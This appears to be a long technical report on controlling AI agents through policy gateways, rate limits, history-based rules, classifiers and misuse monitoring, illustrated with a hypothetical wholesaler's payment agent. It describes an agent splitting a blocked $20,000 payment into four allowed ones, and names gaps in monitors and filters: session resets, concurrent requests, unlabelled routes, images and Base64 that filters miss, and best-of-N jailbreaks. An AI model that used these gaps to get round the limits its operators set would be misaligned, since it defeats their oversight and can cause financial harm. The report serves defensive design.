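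In the team's main example, a musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her album. The system could plausibly record "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, but then members of any band could download the album, and no later check would reveal the error. A wholesaler that lets "branch managers" approve their branch's invoices could easily make the same mistake.

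AWS hasn't published a comparable error rate for AgentCore. Vatsa and colleagues observe that its checks cover general properties, such as validity and conflicts, and don't compare the policy with each requirement. On longer documents from healthcare, education and conference management, direct generation decided 109 of 316 requests correctly, while their system decided 268 correctly. These figures include requests that the generated vocabulary couldn't express.

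In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), other researchers similarly identify interpreting the original text, rather than writing code, as the main difficulty. Asking a model to explain the draft is a weak safeguard for a manager who can't read Cedar. In experiments for *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), models explained policies consistently but still failed to reconstruct equivalent ones.

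Writing the original sentence more carefully helps. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises customers to state exact thresholds and to check that a rule uses the same units as the tool. If the wholesaler's rule assumed cents and the tool took dollars, a limit of 500,000 would allow payments of $500,000 instead of $5,000. AWS's translator sets aside instructions that it can't turn into a rule, such as "act in the customer's best financial interest" or a ban on transfers on bank holidays. A bad translation of either would give the company false confidence.

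### Letting people delete data while stopping agents

AgentCore's rules apply to tools behind a gateway. AWS uses a different mechanism when an agent manages cloud resources, often with the credentials of the developer who runs it. AWS operates MCP servers for this purpose, one of which can call more than 15,000 AWS APIs. Each server adds two labels, known as context keys, to the requests that pass through it. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. The storage service or database that receives the request then applies the customer's usual permissions, which can refer to either label.

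AWS gives a sample policy that denies deletion of stored files when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Under this policy, a developer at the wholesaler with permission to delete files from the invoice archive can still delete an old invoice by hand, but the storage service refuses if a coding assistant tries to delete it through the MCP server with the developer's credentials. The company can apply the same denial to all its accounts with a service control policy, a rule that AWS enforces across an organization. The company could also use the other label to let agents manage a service only through the MCP server meant for that service.

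The labels describe the route a request took, so they only indirectly indicate who made it. Direct calls from the command line carry no label, nor do calls through an MCP server that the wholesaler runs itself. The mechanism is therefore good at preventing accidents by agents that use the expected route, but it does little to contain an agent that can choose another route.

### Google's and Microsoft's gateways

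Google made its Agent Gateway generally available in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). Like AWS's engine, it blocks every connection unless a policy allows it, and administrators can test their policies in a dry run first. In one of Google's tutorials, a mortgage assistant can reach a document store, an email service and an income-verification tool only if its identity passes the policy for each.

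In Google's system, the principal is the agent's own identity, whereas in AgentCore it is the user or program named in the token. Google also spreads the decision over several components. Its general cloud permissions link agents to approved tools, content filters can inspect the traffic, and customers can hand decisions to outside companies. For example, Okta, an identity company, can decide which users and agents may use a tool (Verma and Katkade, 2026, *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance*). A company that already keeps its access rules with Okta doesn't have to rewrite them, but it would be hard to prove anything about the combined decisions of several vendors.

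AWS translates an English rule into code before the agent runs, while Google keeps its "semantic governance policies" in plain language. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes these policies as enforcing business rules at runtime. They are meant to check whether a tool call fits the user's intent, a check that can't be written in Cedar. They are also less predictable than Cedar policies, because an administrator can't run a solver over an English sentence to find out what it will block.

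Microsoft's equivalent grew out of a gateway for traffic between agents and models. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* explains how Azure API Management, its general product for running APIs, authenticates agents, limits how much text they send to a model and checks that text for harmful content. These checks don't determine whether a particular payment may go ahead. Customers need this gateway before they can use the controls on MCP tools in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Microsoft introduced those controls as a preview, and in June 2026 it still listed Toolboxes, a single managed endpoint for tools and their governance, as a public preview (Microsoft, 2026). So a company that wants fixed limits on the contents of each tool call has had a mature option on AWS for longer.

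### Delay and outages

An agent has to wait while the gateway checks its call. AWS promised in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) that agents would stay within bounds "without slowing down," but it gave no figure. Measurements of other systems suggest that evaluating the rule itself takes very little time. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), the decision logic took less than a microsecond, while fetching stored information from a database typically adds 0.1 to 5 milliseconds. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), policy evaluation and audit records added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy on a real MCP server.

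A whole gateway adds more delay. The one in *Cartograph* (2026) added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%, over ten trials. The percentage is low because each call also spent about 650 milliseconds starting a new server process and connecting to it. The same 5 milliseconds would be a much larger share of a call on a connection that was already open.

Keeping reliable evidence can be the slowest part of a check. *CATP* (2026) tested a local policy check with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found a median delay of about 85 milliseconds, roughly 60% more than the same call took without a policy. Much of the delay probably comes from saving a copy of each action and an audit entry to disk so that both survive a crash. People wouldn't notice the delay before a single payment, but it would total 85 seconds for an agent that reads 1,000 invoices one after another.

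An outage is a bigger problem for the wholesaler. If the rules engine fails, the gateway must either let calls through unchecked or block them all. Oswal and Cadeddu's system blocks them, and they list this as a drawback. Blocking calls is the right choice for payments, which can usually wait a few hours.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

Cedar evaluates each request without any record of previous ones, so a model can get around a payment limit even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a genuine invoice for $20,000 arrives from an approved supplier. The gateway refuses the payment because it is over the $5,000 limit, which the wholesaler set so that a manager would handle large invoices. The model, still working on the task, then proposes four payments of $5,000. The gateway allows all four because each is within the limit.

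Different tools can combine in the same way. The wholesaler might let the agent read customer records and email suppliers. A rule can restrict who receives the email, but Cedar can't determine whether the message contains records that the agent read a minute earlier. Surapani and colleagues call the missing control an "aggregation bound" and list it among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. With Cedar alone, the wholesaler's safest option is to remove one of the two tools, even if the agent sometimes needs both.

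## Rate limits, spending caps and rules about sequences

The four $5,000 payments got past the gateway because it checked each one separately. To stop them, it has to keep a record of earlier calls. A count of those calls is enough to slow an agent down, but a rule that adds up amounts or requires a manager's approval needs a fuller history.

### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller may make in a period. Many systems enforce it with the token bucket algorithm, whose tokens are counters unrelated to the access tokens that carry permissions. The *Rate Limiting* guide for agentguard, a small software package for controlling agents, describes a bucket that starts full and loses one token with each call. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full again. If a call arrives when the bucket is empty, the limiter blocks it.

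Suppose the bucket holds at most *b* tokens and *r* new ones arrive each minute. Over *t* minutes, a caller can spend the tokens that were there at the start, at most *b*, and those that arrived in the meantime, at most *rt*. The number of calls therefore can't exceed

*b* + *rt*

agentguard's sample settings allow 60 calls a minute and a burst of 10, so an agent can make at most 70 calls in one minute and 610 in ten. The size of the bucket matters most over a few seconds, and the refill rate matters most over hours.

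Some limiters count calls per window instead. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes a maximum count for each second or minute but doesn't name an algorithm. If such a limiter resets its count at the start of each minute, an agent limited to 60 calls a minute could make 60 calls just before the reset and 60 just after it. A token bucket with a burst limit of 10 would block most of those 120 calls.

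### How much harm before someone notices

A maximum number of calls also gives a maximum amount of damage. Let *T* be the time from the first harmful call until someone cuts the agent off, *h* the most harm that one call can do, and *k* the number of identities the caller holds, each with its own bucket. The total harm *D* is then at most

*D* ≤ *k* × *h* × (*b* + *rT*)

Suppose the wholesaler gives the accounts agent a bucket of 5 payments and refills it at one a minute. The Cedar rule already limits each payment to $5,000. If someone in finance notices a problem and stops the agent after ten minutes, it has made at most 15 payments, worth up to $75,000. Without the rate limit, an agent making one payment a second could have sent up to $3 million in that time.

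This protection depends heavily on somebody watching the account. If nobody looks until the end of an eight-hour day, the bound rises to 485 payments, or about $2.4 million. It also depends on how the wholesaler counts copies. With 50 copies of the agent, each with its own identity and bucket, the ten-minute bound is $3.75 million, more than one copy could have sent with no limit. A single bucket for all 50 brings the bound back to $75,000, although the copies then compete for the same allowance. A website that receives strangers' agents has a harder problem, because anyone who can get new identities for free can make *k* as large as they like.

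The wholesaler can't set the limit very low, because it has to allow for the busiest legitimate hour. If month-end brings ten times the usual number of payments, a fixed limit high enough for month-end will allow ten times the usual number on every other day.

### Limits on requests, model tokens and connections

In August 2026, AWS added rate limits to the gateway that the wholesaler uses. AWS's launch post, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, explains why the limits measure three different things. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests. An agent working on a hard problem may make few requests but use many model tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A long research session can tie up a connection while very little traffic moves. If only one of these were limited, an agent could exhaust a service without reaching the limit.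 A request limit, for instance, counts a 50-millisecond call the same as one that streams text for 90 seconds.

Two of these limits allow more usage than they appear to. The length of a model's answer can't be known in advance, so the gateway applies the token limit using an estimate of the tokens in the prompt and corrects the count after the answer arrives. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* acknowledges that usage can exceed the limit until the count catches up. If an agent sends 20 short prompts at once and each produces a very long answer, the gateway can't count the real total until the model has generated the answers. The connection limit caps how many requests a caller can have open at the same time, but not how long each one lasts. Under a limit of two, a single research session could therefore stay open for hours, while a third session opened beside two others would fail.

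An administrator can set limits for a user, a group, a tool or a model, and can combine them. In one of AWS's examples, basic users share 100 requests a minute, and no individual may make more than 20. For the 50 copies of the accounts agent, the same arrangement would prevent one runaway copy from using up the whole allowance and all 50 together from exceeding it.

These limits depend on the name in the agent's access token. If the agent exchanges the finance manager's token for one that still names the manager, its calls count against the manager's allowance. If it logs in under its own name for the 2 a.m. payment run, limits set for particular users don't apply to it, and the wholesaler has to write a separate limit for the agent. AWS advises customers to include a catch-all entry, because without one, a caller that matches no other entry is subject only to AWS's general quotas.

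The gateway also applies rate limits before the policy engine checks a request, so an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden payment uses up its allowance on refused calls. If other agents share that allowance, their legitimate payments have to wait. Setting a caller's rate to zero avoids this because the gateway then rejects all of that caller's requests at the rate-limit check. It also works as an off switch, although a change can take up to 30 seconds to take effect, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*.

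The most serious weakness is that the gateway lets requests through when the rate-limiting service is unavailable. AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. Letting requests through is sensible when the aim is to share capacity fairly among employees, but it is a poor choice for payments because the $75,000 bound no longer holds during an outage.

The limits also cover short windows of time. A limit of one payment a minute still allows 1,440 a day, far more than most wholesalers need. None of these limits is based on the dollars paid to suppliers. A cap on model tokens, like AWS's dollar limit on model use, limits the wholesaler's bill from AWS, which earns more when agents use more.

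### Rules that use the agent's history

To add up payments, the wholesaler needs a temporal policy, a rule based on the agent's past actions as well as the current request. AWS introduced these policies alongside the rate limits. Administrators write them in Dogwood, the Cedar-compatible language, and the policy engine stores the history outside the agent's code, where the model can't edit it.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event in that history. The engine records a *request* when it authorizes a call, a *response* when the tool finishes successfully, and an *error* when the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. Each event includes the call's inputs, and a response also includes the tool's outputs. A rule can search these events within a time window. The main conditions could serve the accounts agent like this:

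| Condition | What it tests | Possible rule for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | Whether a matching event occurred in the window | Pay an account only if the supplier list returned it in the last hour |
| `count` | How many matching events occurred | Make no more than three payments in five minutes |
| `sum` | The total of an input across matching events | Pay no supplier more than $5,000 in 24 hours |
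| `since within` | Whether a condition has held since an earlier event | Make only one large payment for each approval |

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter checks each condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request, and Cedar then decides as usual.

The following rule, adapted from one of AWS's examples, deals with the $20,000 invoice:

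```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (p: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_payment"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.account: context.input.account,
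          input.amount: dollars
        } && tp(p)))) == paid
    && paid > 5000
};
```

The rule finds every payment request to the same account in the past 24 hours, including the current one, and adds up the amounts. When the agent proposes the first $5,000 payment, the total is exactly $5,000 and the payment goes through. The second would bring the total to $10,000, so the engine refuses it, and refuses the remaining two for the same reason. The supplier still receives $5,000 that a manager never saw, because nothing in the first payment shows that three more will follow.

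A temporal policy can also replace the copied list of account numbers in the Cedar rule. The agent looks up the supplier with a tool call, and a `formerly within` condition requires the payment's account number to match one that the lookup returned. If the model invents a number or takes one from hidden text in an invoice, the payment fails. The model could still look up a real supplier, but the wrong one, and pay it.

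The wholesaler can now also let the agent both read customer records and email suppliers, using a rule that forbids emails for the rest of the session once the agent has read a record. This will block some harmless emails, because the rule applies regardless of what they contain.

Approval rules need more care. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a fictional private bank whose agent needs an adviser's approval for each trade over $25,000. The printed rule checks for an approval call whose *input* was "approved." The agent supplies the inputs to its own calls, so it could approve its own trades unless the approval tool separately checks with a person. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* is safer because it checks the approval tool's *output* and requires the approved stock and number of shares to match the sale. For the wholesaler,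 the equivalent would be approval to send a specific amount to a specific account.

The bank's agent also can no longer trade after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, though it can still look up prices. A similar rule would stop the accounts agent from paying anyone if the finance manager went home and left it running, but it would also stop the 2 a.m. payment run, which is meant to happen with nobody present.

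### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several tool calls at once, which can make a running total inaccurate. According to InfoQ, AWS's announcement of Dogwood describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three $2,000 transfers before any of them has finished. The result depends on whether the rule adds up requests or responses.

| Transfer | Earlier responses | Decision if the rule sums responses | Requests so far, including this one | Decision if the rule sums requests |
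|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

A response enters the history only after the bank completes the transfer. When the engine checks the third transfer, the other two are still in progress, so a rule that sums responses gets a total of zero and lets $6,000 leave under a $5,000 cap. With more simultaneous transfers, the excess would be larger. A request is already in the history when the engine checks the next one, so a rule that sums requests counts all three transfers, and the third takes the total over the cap.

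For this to work, the engine has to check the transfers one after another. If it checked all three at once, none would appear in the others' history. AWS therefore allows only one authorization check at a time in each session. Summing requests can also overcount, though for a cap on payments that is better than undercounting. If the bank rejects a transfer that the gateway allowed, the amount still counts, and the agent may run out of allowance before it has spent the money.

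The same timing problem affects AWS's pattern for single-use approvals, which allows a transfer if no other transfer has *completed* since the approval. The rule has to check responses rather than requests because the current request would otherwise block itself. But if the agent sends two large payments together after one approval, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so both should pass under this rule. If the approval names the account and amount, at worst the wholesaler pays the same invoice twice. A separate limit on the number of payment requests would also prevent that.

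Privy, which provides cryptocurrency wallets to app developers, has a similar gap in its spending caps. It updates the running total only after it signs a transaction, so several simultaneous requests may all pass before any of them counts toward the cap. Privy describes its caps as disaster prevention rather than strict real-time enforcement and advises developers to add a limit on each transaction. With that limit, spending over the cap can't exceed the number of simultaneous requests multiplied by the largest permitted transaction.

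### Starting again with an empty history

A temporal policy covers the events of one session. AWS defines a session by an ID and the user's identity. The agent's program supplies the ID, so the count restarts from zero if the program sends a new one. AWS warns that a session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller."

Hidden text in an invoice may be unable to reset the total by itself, because it affects the model, and the program around the model normally sets the session ID. An attacker who can run code inside the program can reset the total at will, and a developer can do so by accident. If the program opens a new session for each invoice, a supplier that submits four $5,000 invoices on the same day will receive $20,000, although the rule is supposed to stop at $5,000. AWS still recommends narrow sessions, because calls within a session are checked one at a time, even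 when they belong to different tasks. The wholesaler has to balance speed against how much history each rule covers.

Adding or updating a temporal policy also erases the history, because AWS ends every active session that depends on the old set of policies and the agents have to start new ones. If the security team corrects a rule at noon, an agent that has already used its whole daily allowance can use it all again that day.

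No condition can cover more than the past 24 hours. A fraudster who gets an account onto the supplier list could collect $5,000 a day, or $150,000 over 30 days, without breaking the wholesaler's rule. AWS also allows only 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators in each policy, and it limits the history to a single account and region. A monthly budget therefore has to be enforced elsewhere, and the bank is a good place because a limit on the wholesaler's account counts every payment, whichever session or agent it came from.

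Temporal policies also lack Cedar's mathematical guarantees, because Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS acknowledged this limitation in its announcement and gave it as the reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The wholesaler can keep part of the guarantee by leaving its list of approved accounts in an ordinary Cedar forbid rule and analyzing that rule separately. Whatever it proves about that rule will still hold, because no temporal policy can override a forbid rule.

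The loss matters because temporal policies are easy to get wrong, as two more rules in AWS's private-bank example show. The bank wants to cap the total value of trades in a session at $60,000, but the printed rule adds up the cost field on price lookups, so trades don't increase the total. Another rule is supposed to stop the agent from trading in the wrong client's portfolio. It checks that the agent looked up the same client profile earlier, but it never compares the portfolio number. An administrator who copied either rule would have a policy that looks right but doesn't enforce the intended restriction. A trial in log-only mode would reveal the mistake only if it included a sequence that the rule should have blocked.

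Running Dogwood without AWS's gateway takes more work. The open-source interpreter that AWS released in August is for testing, and a production system also needs trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. By late November, AWS had also released the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood. Any such system has to store a detailed record of the agent's calls, which for the wholesaler would include account numbers and perhaps customer data.

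### Runaway loops and single acts

Limits and running totals work best against harm that builds up over many calls. An agent that would otherwise retry a broken tool all night will hit a request limit within a minute or so. A limit also slows an agent that is copying thousands of customer records or deleting files one by one, giving someone time to intervene. These controls work without identifying what the agent is doing wrong, so they can catch failures that nobody predicted. It is less clear how often such runaways happen. AWS cites a McKinsey finding that about 80% of organizations have encountered risky behavior from AI agents, but that figure covers all kinds of risky behavior, and AWS's own examples of loops and overspending are illustrations.

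A rate limit does almost nothing against a single damaging call. Unless the wholesaler blocks the agent entirely, it has to allow at least one call, so the bound on harm can't be lower than the most harm one call can do. One call can delete the whole invoice archive if the tool accepts a folder name, and one email can contain every supplier's bank details.

Required approval is the only one of these controls that can stop such an act, and it works only for actions the company has already identified as dangerous. It also needs a manager who reads each request before approving it. If the wholesaler required approval for every payment, the manager would soon be clicking through dozens a day, so the wholesaler has to set a threshold. A $4,200 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived falls below that threshold. If it is the agent's only payment of the day, the session's history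 gives the gateway no reason to refuse it.

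## Risk checks on content and behavior

No fixed rule catches the payment for goods that never arrived, because nobody can write "fraudulent" as a condition in Cedar. A risk check estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. Some use a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as "prompt injection" or "harassment." Others use an anomaly detector, which looks for behavior that is unusual for an agent. Cloud companies also monitor their customers for misuse and can suspend accounts that break their terms.

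Even when they work as designed, all of these checks miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. Making a check more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false flags.

### Classifiers for prompts, outputs and tool data

Model Armor, Google's classifier service, inspects a prompt before the model receives it and the response before the user does. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists filters for hateful, harassing, sexual and dangerous content, prompt injection, sensitive data such as card numbers, and malicious links. The service reports which filters the text triggered. Customers can set it to only log violations or to block them as well. For blocking, Model Armor returns the result, and the service that called it has to stop the request. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* says Google has built these checks into its Agent Gateway and its own MCP servers, so developers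 don't have to change their code.

Suppose the accounts agent ran on Google Cloud and received the invoice with white text on a white background. Model Armor extracts the text from PDF files, so its injection filter might catch the instruction despite the color. But if the invoice is a scan, its words are part of an image inside the PDF, and Model Armor doesn't screen images embedded in files. It also doesn't decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. Because it examines each prompt separately, it could miss an instruction split between two invoices. The filter would also have nothing to detect in the invoice for goods that never arrived, because that invoice contains no suspicious text.

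Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, an application submits text labeled as input or output, and the service reports whether it intervened and how confident it is for each category of harmful content. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful. In Google's Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient setting and flags content only when the classifier has high confidence.

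AWS's filter for prompt attacks can flag a developer's own instructions as an attack, so AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advises developers to tag the user's text. In its example, the filter checks only the tagged part. If the wholesaler's developers tagged the finance manager's messages but not the invoices, the filter would skip the text most likely to contain an attack.

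In June 2026, AWS introduced a more flexible check for agents (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A program can run it at any step, including just before a tool call and just after a tool returns data. The check returns a score from 0 to 1 and takes no action itself (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). The wholesaler could let its agent continue at a score of 0.2, ask a manager at 0.6 and stop it at 0.9. Like a session policy, though, the check runs only if the agent's own program requests it.

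The companies' published figures don't show which product makes fewer mistakes. Google describes the false-positive risk of its three settings as very low, moderate and high, without percentages. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that Guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. That figure is AWS's own and a maximum, and it doesn't measure how much harmless content the filters block. The wholesaler would learn more by taking a few months of its own invoices, planting attacks in some of them, and running them all through each service in a mode that only records results.

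### Comparing an agent with its past or its peers

An anomaly detector examines a series of actions, unlike a classifier, which examines a piece of text. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection analyzes an agent's logs and traces, including its prompts, outputs and tool calls. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical models that need little compute first pick out unusual sessions. A slower analysis then evaluates those sessions and produces a plain-language explanation, and a final layer examines individual tool calls and their inputs. The service looks for tool misuse, privilege abuse, endless loops, excessive resource use and agents that depart from their assigned role.

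The resulting report goes to the customer's security dashboard. It includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 and references to the detectors and agent activity involved, according to Google Cloud's developer documentation. A separate service, Agent Threat Detection, looks for known signs of an attack, such as connections to blacklisted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

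Whether behavior counts as unusual depends on what it is compared with. A detector that compares the accounts agent with its own past may raise an alarm at every month-end, when payments jump. Comparing it with the other 49 copies avoids this because their payments jump at the same time. But if all 50 copies rely on the same corrupted supplier list, they will misbehave in the same way and none will stand out. Comparing an agent with its own past is impossible if the agent is new, and if an attacker has controlled it since its first day, the attack will look normal. Google's overview doesn't specify which comparison its service uses, and it gives no error rates.

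The analysis runs after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the first bad payment. It can help someone notice the problem sooner. If an alarm led someone to stop the accounts agent after two minutes instead of ten, the most the agent could send under the wholesaler's rate limit would fall from $75,000 to $35,000. But the wholesaler can't use Google's service for its current agent, because the service covers only agents that run on Google's platform and were built with its development kit, and even Google's customers have to request access.

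### One correct flag in 106

Risk checks produce a larger share of false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 106 flags is correct.

If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

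*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the detector caught all of them, only 1 flag in 101 would be correct. Reducing false flags helps far more. At a false-flag rate of 0.01%, about 1 flag in 12 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 105,000.

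A service that blocked everything the detector flagged would therefore stop about 10,000 harmless requests along with the 95 harmful ones. A person using a chatbot can rephrase a question and carry on. False alarms disrupt agents more because agents make many requests in a row. If the detector checks each of 1,000 harmless steps and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of interrupting the job at least once. Automatic blocking makes sense when a false alarm does little damage or when the possible harm is extreme.

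Human review is expensive at this scale. If the service received 10 million requests a day and each flag took five minutes to review, it would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, each of whom would find about one harmful request per working day. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may also start to dismiss flags without reading them.

Stepped-up verification is often a better use of a weak flag. The system pauses the request and requires more evidence, such as a fresh login or a manager's confirmation. If this second check stopped 90% of the harmful flagged requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it would stop about 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be correct. This works only if the second check fails for different reasons than the first. Having another model read the same invoice adds little, while calling the supplier on a number already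 on file could expose a changed bank account. To catch an invoice for goods that never arrived, the wholesaler would have to ask its own warehouse.

The wholesaler can also run the detector where attacks are more common. If 1 in 1,000 invoices from outside the company contained hidden instructions, about 49% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### Misuse monitoring and suspension

Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. With the same detector, an honest customer who sends 300 requests has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of receiving five or more false flags, if the errors are independent.

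Some attacks are also hard to recognize one request at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In "best-of-N jailbreaking," an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Looking at the prompts together would make the repetition obvious.

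Large cloud companies monitor how customers use their AI services. Google Cloud uses classifiers to find suspicious activity and may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Google employees can read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend or end access to its agent platform or to Google Cloud services generally. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt from this logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption. Microsoft has AI models review flagged material first, and employees may review it if the models' confidence is too low. Some Microsoft customers can apply to modify the monitoring, according to the company's privacy documentation.

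Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails its questions to the address on the customer's account. It may suspend access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole, if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't respond. If the wholesaler misses an email, its supplier payments could stop, as could every other agent that uses Bedrock through the same account. Suspension is also a poor way to stop payments in an emergency, because it cuts off the model but doesn't revoke the agent's token at the payments firm. Anyone with a usable copy of that token can still send payments with a different model or none.

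### Who checks a resold model

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through all three large clouds. The company that runs the misuse checks depends on which version a customer buys.

| Where the customer gets Claude | Who processes the data | What happens to prompts sent to the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps them for 30 days |
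| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may review flagged ones |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google | Google keeps them for up to 30 days and may review flagged ones |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed version | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps them for 30 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic requires 30-day retention and may review flagged ones |

The retention periods apply to models that Anthropic considers especially capable, including Claude Fable 5.2, though some customers are exempt. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes how responsibility is divided. Different companies can therefore be in charge of the same model's safety checks in two products with "AWS" in their description. Microsoft explains that Anthropic runs the model on Foundry, even though customers log in and manage access through Microsoft.

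When Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, Bedrock customers who used it had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the security researcher Chris Farris, who objected that this removed Bedrock's main attraction, its position as a neutral barrier between companies and model developers. AWS now keeps the data and does any human review itself. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it shares none of this content with the developer.

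Google's terms are less clear. In August, its abuse-monitoring page said customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's more recent documentation says the data stays in Google's environment.

Keeping the data with the cloud company protects customers' privacy but splits up the evidence of misuse. An attacker could spread an operation across Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API so that each company holds only a third of the prompts. AWS can compare accounts on Bedrock, but Anthropic can't combine those prompts with the ones on its own service. The companies could still warn each other about a suspicious customer without exchanging prompts.

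Data retention for resold models also varies by developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, but it keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes much less customer data, but a request that looked harmless when it arrived won't be available if it later turns out to be part of an attack.

### Monitoring without keeping the prompts

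Many companies buy AI services under zero-data-retention agreements, in which the provider deletes prompts and outputs after answering each request. This would keep the bank details of the wholesaler's suppliers out of the provider's logs, but it also prevents the provider from comparing today's requests with last week's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions.

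Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement put off some customers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how Anthropic handles the data. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 over the requirement, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

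OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to avoid the conflict. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The signal's usefulness will depend on whether it gives OpenAI enough information to tell an attack from a false alarm.

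Anthropic's solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how Anthropic's software searches those logs for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. The software sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate. This suits a bank that wants to know if an intruder is using its account, and the bank's staff can recognize a legitimate task more easily than Anthropic's can. The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning goes to the people doing it. Its safety therefore depends on which customers Anthropic accepts.

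Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the fall of 2026. On Bedrock, eligible customers have full zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31. After that, AWS will again keep their traffic for up to 30 days.

Even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years on the services it runs itself. A false flag can therefore reduce a customer's privacy as well as interrupt a task. Anthropic limits who can read retained conversations and logs each time someone does. Google doesn't let customers encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with their own keys, so they can't cut off access to the logs by withdrawing a key.

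### Wrongful blocking and verified access

Some customers get more false flags than others. AWS acknowledges on its public-sector blog that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, citing police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes about patients in crisis. Their ordinary work may trigger the same filter repeatedly. The 1 in 65,000 calculation fails for them because their false flags aren't independent, and a system that counts flags per account could classify a hospital as a persistent attacker.

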